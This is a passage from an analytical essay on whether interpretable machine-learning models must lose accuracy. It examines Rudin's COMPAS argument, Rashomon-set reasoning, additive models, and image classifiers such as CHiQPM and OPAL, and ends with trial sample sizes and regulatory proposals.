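$$\min_{f\in F_{\text{simple}}}\hat L(f)\;\ge\;\min_{f\in F}\hat L(f)$$

By definition, the best model restricted to be interpretable cannot be more accurate on the training data than the best unrestricted model, but it may be equally accurate, or nearly so. On new data, a restricted model is sometimes more accurate because it is less able to memorise chance patterns in the training data.

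In practice, many researchers see lower accuracy from interpretable classifiers, especially on images. Schlinge and colleagues write that nobody has yet solved the problem of matching black-box accuracy with a truly interpretable model. Jiang and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability inherent in concept bottleneck models, though they add that some versions come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on some datasets.

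### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there must always be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on data.

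Her claim is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. She writes that short rule lists and logistic regression often do about as well as deep networks on such data once it is properly prepared. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rival model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

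- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models have similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

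This reflects poorly on COMPAS, but experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence about deep learning. Rudin's better evidence is that standard machine learning methods do no better on this problem either. But that may be because future arrests are hard to predict from these data by any method.

Rudin also argues that a readable model can end up more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using messy records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, they were able to find and fix mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

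Cynthia Rudin thinks post-hoc explanation is a poor substitute for an interpretable model in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and it may use different features from the model. When the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS recidivism scores, race appeared as a factor, but COMPAS may not depend on race once age and criminal record are accounted for. A judge who can't see how the model works may also not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge.

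Rudin goes too far on one point, when she suggests that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut in John Zech's pneumonia networks, which had learned to recognise the hospital's equipment. ProtoPNet, an interpretable model she helped design, learned to identify birds by compression marks in the images, and its explanations did not reveal this.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

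These examples could be lucky cases, so it would help to know when a readable model of equal accuracy is likely to exist. The usual answer involves the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as all the models whose training error is within some small margin $\theta$ of the best model $\hat f$:

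$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

The Rashomon ratio $R$ is the share of all models that belong to this set. The argument is that if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best, and 526 of the 100,000 are simple. If the simple models are scattered at random among the rest, the chance that at least one of them is good is roughly

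$$1-(1-R)^{526}=1-0.99^{526}\approx 0.995$$

If only 0.1% of the models are good, the chance drops to about 41%, and it would take 5,156 simple models to bring it back above 99%.

Simple models aren't a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Besides a large Rashomon set, their more realistic version requires that every complex model have a simple model close to it, and that a small change in the model cause only a small change in its error.

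These conditions are plausible for a table with a dozen meaningful columns, where a few well-placed thresholds can approximate most smooth curves. They seem very unlikely to hold for raw pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 40,112 is red, answer cardinal" stops working when the bird moves slightly to the left, and no short list of such rules comes close to ResNet-50's accuracy.

Nobody can measure the relevant set of models directly, because it depends on how models perform on data that nobody has collected. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking indirectly by running several standard algorithms and seeing whether they perform about equally well. If they do, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. They also trained decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, on 52 public datasets. On every dataset, the share of good models shrank as complexity increased,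 while the error fell at first and then barely improved.

The check is sensible and easy to run, but it can mislead for images. Many deep networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet, which shows only that there are many good deep networks. A fair check must also include simple models of pixels, which are far less accurate.

### Tables of meaningful numbers

Additive models are probably the strongest interpretable competitors to black-box models on tabular data. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so a doctor can look at the curve for age and see how the predicted risk rises with it. Boosted trees, a common black-box alternative, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

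A plain additive model can't represent the effect of features that matter only in combination. In the earlier loan example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points of risk only when they occur together. If all four combinations are equally common, the true values are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the best additive fit gives −1, 1, 1 and 3, which is off by one point in each case. Adding one term for the pair removes the error and gives the reader a small grid to examine as well as the curves.

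In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues used an additive model with terms for pairs of features to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it was about as accurate as the best unreadable methods they tried. Its curves also showed that it had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, apparently because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor could see the mistake and remove it, though that might slightly lower the model's accuracy on the same records.

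In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for data in tables. That same year, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a large network pretrained on artificial tables, clearly beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An interpretable model that ties with boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best available method.

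For sparse trees, the choice of algorithm matters a lot. Older methods pick one question at a time and never reconsider, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS instead searches for the rule list that minimises

$$\text{share of errors}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, Rudin's formula allows up to one percentage point more training error for each rule removed, so it does trade accuracy for simplicity. She argues that the first few rules usually provide nearly all the accuracy, which seems right for many tabular datasets.

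### CHiQPM and the missing 1%

For photographs, CHiQPM provides some of the best evidence that the cost can be small. It scores each class by adding up five features, and Norrenbrock and colleagues report that it keeps 99% of the accuracy of ordinary networks. These are the accuracies of each network before and after they converted it to CHiQPM:

| Network | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
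| ResNet-50 | 86.6% → 85.3% | 92.1% → 91.9% | 76.1% → 75.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.7% → 83.7% | 91.5% → 91.5% | |
| Inception-v3 | 86.1% → 84.3% | 92.6% → 92.1% | |
| Swin-S | 87.0% → 85.9% | 90.6% → 89.0% | |

"99% of the accuracy" sounds like one extra mistake in a hundred, but its meaning depends on how good the original classifier was. On ImageNet, CHiQPM is wrong 24.7% of the time instead of 23.9%, which is eight more errors per thousand photographs, or 3% more errors than before. On birds with the same network, errors rise from 13.4% to 14.7%, which is about 10% more. If an original classifier has accuracy $a$, keeping 99% of it multiplies the number of errors by

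$$\frac{1-0.99a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier that is right 99% of the time and replaces it with an interpretable one that keeps 99% of that accuracy. The new classifier is right 98.01% of the time, so the error rate rises from 1% to 1.99% and the hospital almost doubles its classification errors.

The disadvantage is larger when CHiQPM has to return a set of possible species. For sets that contain the right bird 90% of the time, its readable method returns 1.73 species on average, while a standard method applied to the same model returns 1.32. At 95%, the averages are 9.05 and 2.41. The readable sets contain birds that look more alike, which may be useful, but nine species is a large set.

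With five features per class, glm-saga scores 58.0% on ImageNet. CHiQPM and its close relatives use the same number but retrain the network after choosing the features, and they all score above 72%. Retraining evidently adapts the hidden layers to a final layer that sums only a few features. The readable final layer loses little accuracy partly because the unreadable layers before it still do most of the computation.

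CHiQPM's features are hardest to interpret on ImageNet, the dataset that best shows its accuracy at scale. Each of its 50 features there serves about 100 classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that features may mix several concepts, and that some ImageNet heatmaps don't seem to highlight what the feature responds to.

### Can the readable version win?

A stronger claim comes from Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, whose prototype classifier often beats the ordinary network it is built on. OPAL reserves five feature maps for each class. At every location in the photograph, all the maps compete for a fixed total of 1, and each map then reports its highest value. The program scales these values to unit length, giving a list $z$, and compares it with a fixed target $a_c$ for each class, which has equal values in that class's five slots and zeros elsewhere. Since both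 have length 1,

$$\lVert z-a_c\rVert^2=2-2\,z\cdot a_c$$

so the nearest target belongs to the class whose five values have the largest sum. The user sees the five locations where those values came from.

Carretero and colleagues tested nine networks on five collections of photographs. The OPAL version was more accurate than the ordinary version in 37 of the 45 comparisons, equally accurate in two, and less accurate in six, by at most one percentage point. The average gain was 2.9 points. If this result holds up, there is no longer a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy on these tasks.

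However, the ordinary networks look undertrained. Carretero and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 72.6% on birds and 71.9% on cars, while the unmodified ResNet-50 in the CHiQPM paper scored 86.6% and 92.1%. With OPAL, their network reached 80.8% and 84.3%, still well below the CHiQPM paper's baseline. The two teams trained differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Carretero and colleagues had cropped their bird photographs to the bird, which should have made the task easier. Their ConvNeXt baselines also got worse with size, from 87.8% on cars for the smallest to 82.1% for the largest.

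Most of OPAL's advantage comes from the bird and car collections, where its average gains were 4.5 and 7.6 points. Across pets, dogs and flowers, the average gain was only 0.9. On ImageNet, OPAL scored 76.1% and the ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny 76.7%. The standard published version of that network scores about 82%, so the training recipe seems to have lowered both scores.

Another of the team's experiments suggests that the gain in accuracy didn't come from readability. They kept the fixed targets but removed the competition between maps and the rule that each map reports only its peak, which tie each value to one place. Accuracy averaged over the five collections was 90.1% without those parts and 90.3% with them. The fixed targets seem to be a good way to train a network even if it doesn't need to be readable. On this evidence, the readable steps didn't lower accuracy, which is still a good result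 for OPAL.

Results for older prototype classifiers depend just as much on the baseline. PIP-Net is 4.6 points less accurate on birds than the ordinary network in the CHiQPM paper, but 0.1 points more accurate than the one in the OPAL paper. On dog breeds, all eight earlier designs in the OPAL comparison were 4.5 to 26.4 points less accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny, though some may never have been tuned for dogs.

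### The price of a named concept

Concept bottleneck models show a clearer loss of accuracy, probably because requiring features to have names restricts a model more than limiting the number of features does. Jiang and colleagues compared their concept bottleneck model with an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features. Their model was 3.45 percentage points less accurate on average across their photo datasets.

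The loss of accuracy also varies between datasets. Blocking the concepts that a language model labels as wrong for a class lowered the classifier's accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-100, but only 0.3 on pets and 0.1 on flowers. If the language model's labels are correct, requiring sensible concepts barely lowers accuracy on flowers but lowers it noticeably on CIFAR-100.

Some of the remaining accuracy comes from a change that makes the model harder to interpret. An ordinary concept model gives each photograph a single score for "crest". This one gives it a separate crest score for every class, such as one for cardinal and another for waxwing. With 200 species and about as many concepts, each photograph has about 40,000 scores.

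High accuracy in a concept model can also be a warning sign, because random words do nearly as well as real concepts when there are enough of them. How much accuracy a model loses by using real concepts depends on whether they are sufficient for the task, which is why Alshami and colleagues' yes-or-no models did well on birds but badly on PartImageNet.

### Which comparison would settle it?

Most of these studies compare a readable classifier with an ordinary one built on the same network. This isolates the effect of readability on accuracy, provided that both get equally good training. For CHiQPM on ImageNet, Norrenbrock and colleagues list about 105 hours of fine-tuning but no training time for the ordinary ResNet-50, presumably because they used a pretrained one. The extra training may have hidden part of the accuracy lost by making the classifier readable.

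Someone choosing a classifier needs a different comparison, with the best alternative they could use. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and newer training recipes bring it to about 81% on ImageNet. Other networks had passed 90% by 2022. CHiQPM's 75.3% is well below both. An interpretable version of a stronger network might close most of that gap, but someone would have to build and test it.

Birds and cars also suit part-based classifiers because their classes differ in visible parts that people already have names for. Norrenbrock and colleagues say their method needs many classes with shared concepts. Classifying scans as lesion or no lesion involves only two classes, which have much less to share.

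A hospital that wants to detect pneumonia should have one team build the most accurate classifier it can, and another team work with radiologists to build the best readable one. It should then test both on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, because a shortcut can make the unreadable model look better than it is. The hospital should compare how many cases each model misses at the same rate of false alarms, and ideally also test radiologists working with each model.

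The test also has to be large enough. If exactly one of the two models is right on a share $q$ of the cases, the number of cases needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ in accuracy is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,q}{d^2}$$

With $q=0.1$, detecting a difference of 0.8 points takes about 12,000 cases. Researchers running a trial with 500 patients could easily miss a difference of nearly four points and report that the models were equally good.

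This is awkward for Rudin's main policy proposal, which would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Small trials find few differences, so they would benefit sellers of interpretable models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Hardly anyone could prove that, so the stricter version would effectively ban black boxes from those decisions.

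Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This seems much more workable, since it forces companies to try an interpretable model and shows buyers how much accuracy they would lose by choosing it. The report should include the number of test cases and the difference in errors, because a claim like "99% of the accuracy" would look reassuring on almost any product.
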